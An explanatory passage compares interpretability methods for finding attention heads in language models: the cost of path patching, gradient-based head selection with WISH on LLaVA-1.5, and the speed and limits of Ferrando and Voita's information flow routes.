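Path patching is slow because it tests one head at a time. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts. With two extra runs per head for each pair, testing all 144 heads on 200 pairs would take about 57,600 runs. They repeated this search at each step back through the circuit. Path patching also requires someone to design the second set of prompts. WISH avoids most of the repetition by estimating the effect of every head from gradients. It selected 71 of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads for the word "sheep" in one caption the model produced.

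In 2024 Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita proposed information flow routes, a method reported to be about 100 times faster than patching. Using a single run of the model, it works backwards from the last position to build a graph of the connections that contributed most to a prediction. It needs no second prompt, so researchers can apply it to ordinary text as well as to matched templates.

The method measures contributions with ALTI's distance rule, so a connection's score can't show whether a head made "Mary" more or less likely. It also takes the attention weights as given, so the score can't show that the second "John" directed the name movers' attention, even if the graph includes the heads that carried the signal. Using the graph to choose which heads to patch takes little compute, but patching is still needed to establish what those heads do.
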